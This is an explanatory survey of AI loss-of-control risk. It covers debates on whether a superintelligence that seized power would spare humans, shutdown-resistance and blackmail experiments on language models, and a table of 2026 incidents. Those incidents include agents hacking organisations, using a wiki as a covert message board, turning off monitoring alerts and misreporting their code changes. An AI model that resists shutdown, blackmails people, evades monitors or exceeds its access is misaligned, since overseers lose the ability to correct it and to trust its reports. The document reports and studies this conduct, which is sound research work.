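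This route changes the four-step claim a good deal. The indifference belongs to a whole economy as much as to any one agent, and no agent has to resist shutdown to protect a goal. People could switch off each system separately, but a company that did so would go bankrupt, and a country might fall behind its rivals. To reverse the process, many of them would have to act together while they still had enough influence to be heard. The loss becomes harder to undo over time, with no single moment when it becomes permanent.

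Critics have doubted that the process would run so smoothly. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that several accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people steadily lose power. That assumption needs a defence, because millions of people losing their incomes would have strong reasons to interrupt the progress, and at first they would still be able to vote and strike. Companies also need customers who can pay, at least until machines buy most of what they sell.

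Comparing AI with past technology gives grounds for both reassurance and concern. Industrialisation brought exploitation and harsh conditions, but workers later won better pay and the vote, partly because factories still needed them. Narayanan and Kapoor take slow social damage from AI very seriously, more so than the risk of a takeover, but they think such damage is unlikely to be existential. They expect people to keep a role in supervising AI. Kulveit and colleagues worry about what happens if that role stops being useful to the institutions that provide it.

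Alignment in the usual sense would not necessarily prevent gradual disempowerment. An AI that perfectly obeys its owner may help push people out of the economy by maximising its company's profits. A safeguard against takeover, such as a reliable off switch, helps only if somebody has the power and sufficient reason to use it.

### Estimates and positions in 2026

Experts have put very different numbers on the danger, and they have often been answering different questions:

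| Source | Event | Period or condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 and 2022 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | About 5%, later over 10% |
| Yudkowsky, 2022 | AI kills everyone | If developers build powerful AGI with the methods they had | Close to certain |
| Tegmark, 2026 | People lose control | Next few decades, if developers race without restraint | "Way above 50%" |

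Tegmark's figure could be consistent with a much lower overall estimate. Someone might put the probability of losing control at 70 per cent if developers race without restraint and at 5 per cent if they don't. If the two futures are equally likely, the overall probability is about 38 per cent. If the chance of an unrestrained race is only one in ten, it is about 12 per cent. Yudkowsky's near-certainty is also conditional, since he thinks people could avoid the disaster by not building the system.

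Narayanan and Kapoor reject such numbers as a basis for policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of earlier accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules of the game. Loss of control has no earlier cases and no reliable model, so the estimates are personal judgements that can differ by a factor of ten or more. Carlsmith largely agreed that his own figures were unstable and said they changed with his mood. He published them because a phrase like "significant risk" can hide even larger disagreements. His figures let a reader see which premise to argue about, but they don't show that anyone knows the probability to within a few percentage points.

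The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, concluded that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to cause the kind of loss of control it discussed, but were improving in relevant areas, such as working without supervision. It also found that experts disagreed widely about how likely such a loss of control was.

Some of that disagreement is about when superintelligence will arrive. Melanie Mitchell's low opinion of present systems is a reason to doubt that the danger is close. A person can agree with her and still agree with Tegmark about what would follow if developers raced to build much stronger systems. Narayanan and Kapoor reject more of the argument, because they expect people to keep control even if capabilities rise without limit.

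## Whether a superintelligence in power would keep humans alive, 2023 to 2026

If a misaligned superintelligence seized effectively all power and nobody could take it back, human survival would depend on what the superintelligence did with the planet. Alignment researchers have debated this question at length since 2023, though parts of the debate go back at least to 2007. Keeping people alive would take almost none of such a machine's resources, but a machine that gave human welfare no weight would not set aside even that small amount.

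### What complete indifference implies

In 2023 Nate Soares asked why an AI that was truly indifferent to people wouldn't leave them alone and mine asteroids instead. He answered that people depend on resources the AI could use. He cited a calculation, which he had not checked for years, that burning the living things on a square metre of the Earth yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. If the AI enclosed the Sun in solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), the Earth would freeze. He argued that the AI could use both the asteroids and the Earth, because an indifferent agent takes anything whose value to it exceeds the effort of collecting it.

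Ten days of sunlight would be a small, one-time gain for the AI. Soares thought that even a small boost might matter, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. An AI that set out slightly sooner would reach a few more of them.

Soares also gave a reason for the AI to kill people that would apply even if the Earth held nothing useful. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, and the new one might be a serious rival. He expected the AI to find it easier to take people apart than to guard against this indefinitely. Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, disagreed, arguing that the AI could run several superintelligent police for every person without using much more energy than people's bodies do.

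People often object that humans haven't exterminated cows. Soares replied that people keep cows because nobody can yet turn a cow's parts into something more useful. The horse population fell dramatically when cars made horses less useful, and the remaining horses are there because some people like them. By this reasoning, a superintelligence would keep people only if it preferred having them to whatever else it could make from the same materials.

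When others challenged the argument, Soares stressed that it applied only to an AI that gives people no weight. He argued separately that making an AI care even a tiny bit would be almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. His conclusion is hard to dispute if the AI is completely indifferent, because it would sacrifice people for even the smallest gain. Shulman thought the argument still left out some reasons an indifferent AI might have to spare people, such as their value for science or trade.

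### The price of sparing people

Paul Christiano guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Most of the gain comes from speed, because building factories and power stations as fast as possible would wreck the climate, and an AI that kept the Earth habitable would have to build slightly slower. Christiano thought the delay would be closer to a month than a year. If the expansion of the universe puts everything out of reach at a steady rate over ten billion years, a month's delay would lose the AI one part in 120 billion of those resources.

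If keeping humans alive took only a trillionth of an AI's resources, very slight care would be enough. A trillionth of the world economy is about $100 a year, and Christiano pointed out that people willingly spend far more on preserving the environment, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He estimated that humanity devotes over a millionth of its resources to protecting what weaker creatures want. Since humans are the only minds of this kind anyone has observed, he found it strange to be confident that an AI would care a million times less.

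One objector accepted that people may spend a millionth of their resources on protecting animals, but pointed out that they spend much more on eating them. The objector concluded that an AI's small concern for humans would protect them only if the AI's other goals did not give it a larger reason to harm them.

Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover kills billions of people at around 50 per cent. He considered it possible that an AI would kill people for their resources because it cared nothing for them, but thought other causes more likely. A weak AI might have to kill people to win, while a strong one might dislike them, be in a hurry, or want to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre.

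He thought the most likely cause was conflict between AIs, in which a few days could matter a great deal. If two rivals each double their industry every ten days, one that pauses for a day to protect people falls about 7 per cent behind. That delay could make it lose the war, even though the pause would barely set back the AIs as a group.

Soares doubted that an AI that cared slightly about humans would care in the right way. He said it might spend a trillionth of its resources on granting people's wishes, and perhaps only the most careful people would wish for things that left them alive and well. He also suspected that if humans met a young alien species, they would rather teach it the meaning of friendship than give it what it wanted. Christiano answered that an ordinary helper tries something else when creatures dislike the help they are getting. The exchange moved Soares somewhat towards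 thinking that a misaligned AI would keep people alive and warp them in a direction it preferred, rather than kill them.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thought that an AI that began by caring about humans might stop after long reflection, much as people stopped caring about the spirits that made their crops grow once they no longer believed in spirits. The AI might decide that "what existing humans want" was a confused idea, and care about some idealised creature instead. Christiano did not believe that reflection would destroy 99 per cent of people's kindness to creatures that already exist. Both were relying on intuition, because nobody has watched any mind reflect for that long.

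### The billionaire and the sunlight

Some enthusiasts for faster AI development argue that the solar system is so big that superintelligences would leave the Earth alone. Yudkowsky disputes this in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). A planet of radius r at a distance d from the Sun receives r²/4d² of its light, which for the Earth is about 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup>. An AI that left a hole in its Dyson sphere to keep the Earth lit would give up that fraction of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77. Yudkowsky argues that an AI's vast resources are no more reason to expect it to spare the Earth this light than Arnault's wealth is to expect him to give a stranger $77.

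People might hope to buy the sunlight instead. David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours to make either amount. If each wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia works 26 hours without trade and Sylvania works 50. If Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania works 45.

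The law of comparative advantage assumes that both countries continue to exist. It doesn't show that one country gains more by trading with the other than by taking its land. A horse that does $8 worth of work a day and eats $10 worth of hay costs its owner money, whatever its comparative advantage. To keep their sunlight through trade, people would have to use it to make something that a superintelligence valued more than what it could make from the same light. Yudkowsky thought it would be odd if they could.

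He also explained why he expected some superintelligence to want all the sunlight. Companies make money from AIs that keep working on hard problems until they succeed. If OpenAI built one that escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another.

Readers objected on LessWrong, where the post appeared as *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*. One reader estimated that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, more than a million times $77. Yudkowsky had partly anticipated this objection, arguing that if Arnault gave $77 at a time to causes picked at random, his fortune would run out after about 2.2 billion gifts, and that there are many more possible causes than that.

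But people would not be asking for a random gift. One commenter changed the story so that Arnault takes over your company, which earned $77 a year, and builds it into one that earns $170 billion. You ask him to keep paying you the $77 so that you don't starve. The commenter expected the real Arnault to agree, though a superintelligence might not. Another commenter doubted that an AI at the end of a long line of AIs would see people as special, since every earlier version could ask for a planet too.

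Commenters also disagreed about whether an AI could kill people without losing anything. If people can fight back, the attempt may lose the AI more than a billionth of its resources. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that an AI with the microscopic machines he describes could kill everyone before anybody noticed. If they are right, the risk of resistance would not deter it.

Yudkowsky's comparison refutes the argument from the size of the solar system, which is all he said it was meant to do. Christiano's argument depends instead on the AI caring slightly about humans, and one of Yudkowsky's own figures supports it. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If an AI wanted to keep people alive, it could power their bodies without leaving a hole in its Dyson sphere.

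### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, combined these considerations into an estimate in 2025. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he assumed that misaligned AIs had taken effectively all power and considered three ways in which people might die:

- The AIs kill them in order to win, or to hold on to power afterwards.
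- The AIs' industry destroys the conditions people need, for instance by boiling the oceans.
- The AIs want people dead, or want to change them so drastically without their consent that it amounts to death.

Industry would kill everyone if the AIs had no motive to prevent it. Greenblatt thought that protecting people would probably delay the AIs by less than a month and use well under a billionth of their eventual resources. He gave an 85 per cent chance that they would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20 per cent chance that such a motive would not be enough. These estimates imply that the AIs would have a small but sufficient motive in 68 per cent of takeovers (0.85 × 0.8).

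He adjusted this upwards for two reasons. He thought there was perhaps a 30 per cent chance that concern for people would make up more than a thousandth of everything the AIs cared about. That much concern would overcome most obstacles. The AIs might also not want to expand quickly. He arrived at a 25 per cent chance that industry would kill a large share of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance that it would kill everyone.

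| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| The takeover itself | About 25% of people on average, if industry has not killed everyone | 5% |
| AIs that want people dead or transformed | 8% chance that many people die | 4% |

The chances of extinction add up to about 25 per cent. Greenblatt estimated that about 35 per cent of people would die in the other 75 per cent of cases. The expected share of humanity that dies is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 51 per cent. He called these low-effort notes on a very speculative subject, so the figures are more useful for showing which guesses matter most than as precise estimates.

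The result depends heavily on the 85 per cent estimate. One reader followed the same reasoning but thought there was at most a 10 to 15 per cent chance that the AIs would care even a little. At 12.5 per cent, with everything else unchanged, the AIs would have a small but sufficient motive to keep humans alive in only 10 per cent of takeovers, instead of 68 per cent. Industry would then kill most people in nearly every takeover.

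### When slight care is not enough

Greenblatt's other main guess, the 20 per cent, covers AIs that care slightly about people but let them die anyway. Suppose that keeping people alive is worth a millionth of everything an AI values, and that it would lose a billionth through the month's delay. The benefit is a thousand times the loss, so the AI waits. If the AI is impatient and would lose 1 per cent by waiting, that loss is 10,000 times the benefit, so it goes ahead, even though it cares about people exactly as much as before.

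An AI could behave like this without being very impatient by human standards. Discounting the future by 1 per cent a month is like requiring a return of about 13 per cent a year on an investment. A motive of one millionth would be enough only if the AI discounted the future by less than about 0.0012 per cent a year, and hardly any human institution is so patient. The claim that an AI would lose little by sparing people therefore assumes that it cares about the distant future almost as much as the present.

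Greenblatt pointed out that impatience also makes a takeover less likely. An impatient AI loses much of the world's value while it is still trying to conquer it, and it has more reason to accept a deal that people offer now. An AI could also avoid most of the delay by putting people in shelters, or by scanning their brains and running them as software, and then letting its industry ruin the Earth. Greenblatt thought that keeping people only as software might take a trillionth of the AI's resources or less. He counted this as survival if the people would accept it on reflection, but Soares thought most people would call it death.

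An AI might also never get round to saving people. Human organisations are bad at pursuing tiny priorities unrelated to their main work, even ones that take few resources. Greenblatt thought AIs running an enormous industrial expansion might do better, but he did not rule out this failure.

Competition among AIs could cause a different kind of failure. AIs that spend nothing on people may grow faster than the others, and if they build their own successors, kindness could become rarer with each generation. Christiano thought there would be very little pressure against tiny amounts of kindness. That is true if kindness takes a billionth of an AI's resources, but the pressure would be much greater in a war where any delay mattered. A kind AI could compete as hard as the others and help people after the war, but by then the people it meant to save might be dead.

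### A more polarised estimate

A commenter named Levin replied to Greenblatt that a takeover was unlikely to kill about half of humanity. He expected the outcome to be close to nobody or close to everybody, and gave these figures for superintelligence in general, including cases without a takeover:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Extinction, or a few people kept as if in a zoo | 29% |
| Between 1% and 99% of people die | 8% |
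| Fewer than 1% of people die | 63% |

Levin compared this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles produces a crash that half the passengers survive. He also expected societies to hold out against an attack up to a point and then collapse. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they are full, and an army can protect civilians until it loses.

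He doubted in particular that industry would kill billions of people as a side effect. If the oceans were about to boil, people would fight back desperately. Either they would defeat the AI before it was strong enough, or it would exterminate them to end the threat. His argument is convincing for an AI that still has something to fear from people, but weaker for the overwhelmingly powerful AI that Soares and Yudkowsky described, which could ignore or restrain people.

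Levin put expected deaths at 89 per cent if an AI took over. That figure fits his table if every takeover falls in the first two rows and half the people in the second row die on average, since (29 + 4) / 37 is about 0.89. On that reading, he thinks there is practically no chance that a takeover would spare nearly everyone, the outcome that slight care is supposed to produce. One of his reasons was that AIs may not be rational enough to spare people. Current systems that defy people often seem to be hallucinating or acting out a malicious character, and a superintelligence with similar faults might kill everyone even if doing so greatly damaged its own interests.

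### Care learned from people

Christiano thought machine learning might produce slight kindness for much the same reasons as human history did. AI systems learn to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and developers reward the systems for treating people well. Other participants added that today's AIs learn from human writing, which is full of concern for others. This is evidence about systems that developers might build, whereas the orthogonality thesis is about every possible mind.

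How much of this concern for people a misaligned AI would keep depends on what has gone wrong. If it has learned a distorted version of what its developers wanted, it may still care about people to some degree. If it has learned an unrelated goal and only pretended to share theirs, it may not care at all. An AI could also learn cruelty from human writing, which records plenty of it. Commenters on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* asked why an AI that picked up a trillionth part of kindness wouldn't pick up as much enjoyment of power, or of its enemies' suffering.

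Byrnes, in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), argued that training on human data would not make a superintelligence kind. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) An AI that can found companies or invent new sciences can't be choosing its actions at random, so something must explain how it finds actions that work. Byrnes thought only two explanations were realistic:

- Imitation. The AI does what a skilled person would do. Byrnes believed that language models get nearly all their abilities this way, and that they are not ruthless because the people they imitate are not.
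- Consequentialism. The AI wants certain things to happen and searches for actions that bring them about. A search of this kind uses any means available unless somebody finds a way to prevent it. It turns "it's good if the human is happy" into a plan to drug the human, and "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying".

Byrnes argued that only consequentialism can take an AI far beyond what people already know. He imagined sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans invented language, science and industry without textbooks. To do something similar, the models would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep, and Byrnes thought they would have to judge ideas by their results. Over time, this would dilute whatever the models had learned from people. He concluded that a superintelligence would be ruthless, whether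 or not developers built it from language models, unless they first invented a technique to prevent this.

A commenter replied that humans pursue results too, and that their social instincts keep most of them from being ruthless. A model that imitated humans well enough might acquire both their inventiveness and their restraint. Byrnes answered that a model can imitate Joe today and Joe after a month of studying a kind of mathematics new to him, but not Joe's process of learning. The commenter also noted that developers increasingly train language models by rewarding results. If Byrnes is right, more of this training should make models more ruthless, and researchers can check for that before anyone builds a superintelligence.

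An AI could be as ruthless as Byrnes expects and still give people some weight. A ruthless agent that gave human survival a millionth of its concern would save people if that took only a billionth of its resources, because that would be a good trade by its own standards. But if it cared only that humans were alive, it might keep them sedated in storage, since that would take fewer resources than giving them a planet. Byrnes's argument therefore supports Soares's fear that an AI would care about people in the wrong way more strongly than it supports the view that an AI wouldn't care about them at all.

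### Trade with other powers

An AI that cared nothing for people might still spare them if someone else offered it something in return. Soares accepted that an AI might store scans of human brains in case it later met aliens who wanted to buy them, and that the aliens might then give the people a small place to live. He didn't think this answered the question of why the AI wouldn't leave people alone, because it would have destroyed their world first. The scenario also requires aliens who care enough about humans to offer the AI more than it could gain by using its resources in other ways.

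Some writers put more hope in acausal trade, in which two agents who can never communicate each do something the other wants. Each cooperates because it can work out how the other reasons and expects the other to cooperate only with agents that also cooperate. The superintelligence's trading partner might be a civilisation in a distant part of the universe, or humans in another branch of quantum history who aligned their AI.

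In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares had already argued against the idea that a paperclip maximiser would have game-theoretic reasons to leave humanity a few stars. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), Matolcsi tried to build a version of the idea that would withstand Soares's criticisms. The earliest version Matolcsi knew of was one that Rolf Nelson posted on a message board in 2007. If humans somewhere align a superintelligence and gain control of many planets, they could use some of the planets to run simulations of societies like ours that a young AI could not tell from reality. If an AI took over in a simulation, left people free on Earth and permanently changed its own code so that it would never harm them, the humans running the simulation would reward it with ten real planets.

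An AI that has just taken over the real world would then have to consider that it might be in one of these simulations. Suppose it gives that a probability p. If it spares people, it gains ten planets in a simulation and loses one in the real world, so it gains on average when 10p > 1 − p, or when p is above 1/11 (about 9 per cent). Matolcsi's simulators would reward only AIs that committed to sparing people early, before they were clever enough to find out whether their world was real.

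Soares had three objections to trades of this sort. Humanity might have almost no chance of success in any branch of history that resembles this one. If success requires 75 coincidences, each with an even chance, it happens in about one branch in 4 × 10<sup>22</sup>, and the humans in successful branches could hardly offer enough in trade to secure a single star for those in the others. They also wouldn't know whether the AI wanted paperclips or giant gold obelisks. And they might prefer to use their planets for something else.

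Matolcsi thought humanity's chances were much better than that, especially counting histories that split from this one up to 200 years ago. The simulators in his proposal wouldn't need to guess what an AI wanted, because the AI could use its ten planets almost as it liked. He also promised to contribute from his own share of the future if he lived to have one, and expected some others to do the same.

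The calculation leaves out the possibilities that other civilisations might run simulations for other reasons and reward something else, and that an AI might care only about its own world. Greenblatt counted trade of this kind among the reasons to expect an AI to have a small motive to spare people, but noted that it works only if the AI cares about such deals at all. Christiano thought such considerations gave AIs more reason to spare people than any kindness of their own. If he is right, people's survival could depend on how an AI reasons about situations no human has faced.

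### Survival by permission

Greenblatt doubted that anyone should act very differently if a takeover would kill 25 per cent of people rather than 90. Christiano agreed that the difference added little to the case for preventing a takeover. Shulman thought the difference mattered for honesty, because most people care much more about whether their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies.

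People who live because an AI has decided to spare them have not regained control. They can't make it keep any agreement. An AI willing to give up a millionth of its resources to spare the Earth would do so if that required only a billionth. If a war with a rival AI raised the requirement to a thousandth, that willingness would no longer protect them, and they would have no say in the decision. If the AI cares slightly about humans, that weakens only the step about indifference in the four-step claim. The AI can still resist correction, defeat anyone who tries to correct it and stay in power.

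An AI that spared people would also have reason to keep them weak. Soares's point about rivals applies to a kind AI as well as an indifferent one, because people left free to build a second superintelligence might build one that could overthrow the first. Even in Matolcsi's bargain, one of the most generous proposed, the AI leaves people free on Earth for at least a billion years but never lets them build another dangerous AI. That would remove one of the few ways they might take back power.

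## How AI systems behaved when they had to be stopped, 2024 to 2026

No existing AI system is superintelligent, and none has taken power. But since 2024, researchers and companies have often seen what AI systems do when someone tries to stop or correct them, and how long people take to notice that a system needs to be stopped. This evidence bears mainly on two of the claim's four steps: that an agent would resist correction, and that it would be powerful enough to succeed.

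### Shutdown tests

The earliest tests were questionnaires. Perez and colleagues (2023), as reported in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), found that larger models expressed stronger preferences for keeping their goals, and that more training on human ratings made models more likely to express a wish to avoid shutdown. Such answers are weak evidence of what a model would do. In December 2024, *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, by Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, described models that could act. Some models with a strong goal tried to disable a monitoring mechanism that interfered with that goal.

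In 2025, Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, ran more than 100,000 shutdown trials on 13 language models for *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. Each model worked through a simple task on a computer and learned partway through that asking for the next question would trigger its shutdown. The experimenters counted it as resisting if it still answered later questions. Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the models that sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish the task.

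Rates of resistance to shutdown varied greatly between models. *Existential Indifference* (2026) puts the highest at 97 per cent, in tests where the model was explicitly told not to interfere. By contrast, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* treats one model separately and suggests that most of the results for the other twelve could count as evidence against widespread resistance. Models were less likely to obey the instruction not to interfere when it was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing rules, than when it was in the user's message.

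The models averaged more than 7,500 trials each, so chance is unlikely to explain these results. But every trial was a variation on one situation, so they don't show how often the same models would resist in other situations.

Researchers at Google DeepMind offered a less alarming explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. They read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning and found that it was trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. When they stated in the prompt that accepting shutdown took priority over the task, the model stopped resisting. Clearer instructions had also reduced resistance in Palisade's earlier tests, but some of OpenAI's models still often disobeyed.

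An ambiguous instruction and an instrumental reason to stay on can both help explain why a model resists shutdown. A model that blocks its shutdown to finish a list of questions behaves much like Omohundro's chess robot, except that its goal comes from a user's request. This is evidence that a task alone can produce resistance, but not that the model would protect itself when it had nothing left to do. If ambiguity is the cause, developers can fix it by ranking the instructions, but only for conflicts they foresee and only while the model treats the ranking as binding.

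*Revisiting the shutdown problem* separates three claims that people often confuse. The first is that some leading systems now resist shutdown in some situations. The second is that some future systems will too, unless developers intervene substantially. The third is that future systems will resist even when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Palisade's experiments support the first claim, and the second is a fairly modest extrapolation. But no experiment has tested stakes close to those in the third, and a system that ignores a shutdown notice to finish a quiz might well accept one to save lives.

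### Tests on newer models

Some tests from 2026 examine replacement instead of shutdown. *Existential Indifference* describes a benchmark by Migliarini and colleagues in which a model decides whether to approve a software upgrade, once as the installed version and once as the proposed replacement. The researchers infer a bias towards self-preservation if the model invents costs of switching when it would be replaced but dismisses equivalent costs when it would be the replacement.

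Potter and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which models act to preserve another model. Narayanan and Kapoor propose using some AI systems to supervise others, but a supervising model that behaved this way could obstruct another model's shutdown even if it had no concern for its own survival.

None of these tests reveals a motive. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* gives a small model a choice between "KEEP" and "STOP" in invented shutdown scenarios, and cautions that choosing KEEP doesn't demonstrate an intention to preserve itself. Choosing STOP doesn't demonstrate that a model will always accept shutdown either, since it might behave differently halfway through a long task with internet access.

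The UK AI Security Institute tested agents that had access to the live internet. According to *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026), a short article in a trade outlet, the agents took unauthorised action there in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8 per cent. At that rate, 30 independent runs would have a 92 per cent chance of producing at least one such action. Developers run evaluations by the thousand, so even a low rate would make incidents routine.

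In another of the institute's tests, the Anthropic model Mythos 5 ignored correction. Its task was to break into a simulated network and retrieve data. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) recounts that after the model's first attempts failed, it created fake identities to pressure a real software developer into approving malware. Anthropic told the model that it was on the wrong path and was dealing with real people, but found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began". Anthropic said its newer models are less likely to act this way.

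Telling a system to change course is the mildest form of correction because, unlike turning off the computer, it works only if the system complies. Mythos 5 is therefore evidence that a system can keep going despite instructions to change course, but not that people couldn't stop it.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic's June 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the model read emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs. In a more extreme scenario, an executive was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert that would bring help. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some runs.

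These results are weaker evidence of indifference than they seem. In the formula U = G + wH, an agent that lets a man die to avoid replacement appears to give human welfare a weight w close to zero. But it could do the same with a higher w if it thought an enormous amount depended on its goal. The models may also have been following the pattern of stories in which a machine with a secret and a deadline usually does something sinister. Anthropic had deliberately left them few good options, and knew of no real deployment where a model had done anything similar.

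Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive far more often when it wrote that the situation was real (55 per cent of runs) than when it wrote that it was in a test (6.5 per cent). This might mean that tests understate how badly models behave. However, the experimenters did not assign the beliefs, so something else about those runs could have affected both what the model believed and what it chose to do.

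At most, the study shows that a model's concern for people can fail under pressure. The same models treat people considerately in most conversations, so the study doesn't show that they lack concern. A superintelligence with equally unreliable concern might spare people in some circumstances and sacrifice them in others, rather than being consistently indifferent to them.

In a real incident in June 2026 that shared one feature with the experiment, an internal OpenAI model downloaded 24 years of data about hospital beds from a government website after the site refused it access. According to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026), which relays reporting by *Fortune*, the model's notes contained repeated questions about whether its actions were ethical, but it carried on. This fits Bostrom's argument that an agent can recognise a moral consideration without acting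 on it, although a model's written reasoning is not a reliable record of what caused its behaviour.

### When people noticed

The experiments test how systems respond to a stop signal. Incidents during 2026 also tested whether people would send one in time:

| Incident | Happened | Noticed | Stopped | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models breach three organisations during security tests | From April | In a later review of test records | Over before anyone noticed | July 30 |
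| OpenAI agents use a German programming wiki as a message board | From May | June, by a moderator | June 22 | September 4, by outside researchers |
| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare statistics portal | June 18 | August | Over before anyone noticed | September 24 |
| An OpenAI model spends money from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet | June 26 | September | Over before anyone noticed | October |
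| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | July 11 to 13 | By July 13 at Hugging Face; July 19 to 20 at OpenAI | July 13 by Hugging Face; July 20 by OpenAI | July 16 by Hugging Face; July 21 by OpenAI |
| An agent in an OpenAI training run makes unauthorised contact with an outside chatbot | September 20 | By September 25 | By September 25 | By September 25 |
| OpenAI coding agents weaken a system that monitors them | October 3 and 6 | The same days | No automatic stop | October 20 |

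The Medicare portal held totals for health spending and drug subsidies, and the Australian government found that the agent had reached no personal information. OpenAI told the government on September 10. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public two weeks later, 98 days after it happened, and complained that the company had taken too long, according to the Associated Press.

Anthropic found its three breaches by reviewing more than 141,000 evaluation runs. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported on September 10 that the company had since revealed a fourth case of unauthorised access. Google confirmed on September 18 that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test in May, but only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

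The wiki case came closest to the resistance the theory predicts. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that the agents made about 17,000 posts on a site that had received around 20 edits in the previous decade. When moderators started deleting pages in June, one agent directed the others to a backup page, as Fortune (2026) reported. The agents were trying to keep a useful channel open rather than to keep themselves running. OpenAI knew about the episode weeks before the researchers published it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company stayed silent because it considered the misbehaviour similar to cases it had already shared.

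People noticed the October cases on the day they happened, which looks like a great improvement. One agent had been told not to send messages, took this to apply to the monitoring system as well, and turned off alerts. Another removed the monitoring from a piece of code and gave a false account of what it had done. Neither case was serious enough under OpenAI's rules to trigger an automatic stop, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026). OpenAI has since extended its automatic review so that it can stop such work. The company told Ghaffary (2026) that it did not "yet have a satisfying explanation" for the behaviour (*Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*).

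Part of the apparent improvement may come from delays in detection. An incident in October that takes people three months to notice cannot appear on a list compiled before January, so the most recent incidents on any such list are the ones people caught quickly. Financiarul counted 19 incidents on OpenAI's disclosure page, most of which happened in May or June and were identified or published months later. The rate of late discoveries for the autumn will not be clear until 2027.

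### How many incidents there have been

Published totals differ because they cover different kinds of incidents. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, which need not involve loss of control.

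California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the company had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that the figure comes from OpenAI's own reports, that it doesn't mean there were 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has ruled on the allegations.

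These cases, like the wiped database, may count as loss of control under the European Union's definition but not under the International AI Safety Report's, because people could regain control.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI's agents broke into its systems while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills with some safeguards switched off. The warning signs began two months earlier, as OpenAI recorded in its technical report of August 2026:

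- On May 12, an agent in training left a message for other agents on an internal service. By May 26, agents had reached the internet without permission, and around that time an internal team noticed signs of both problems.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation but decided that they did not need to stop the evaluation.
- On July 4, the agents' activity made the internal service crash. Responders discovered the next day that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and rebuilt it.
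- On July 7, OpenAI resumed the evaluations. Early on July 8, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents reached the internet again.

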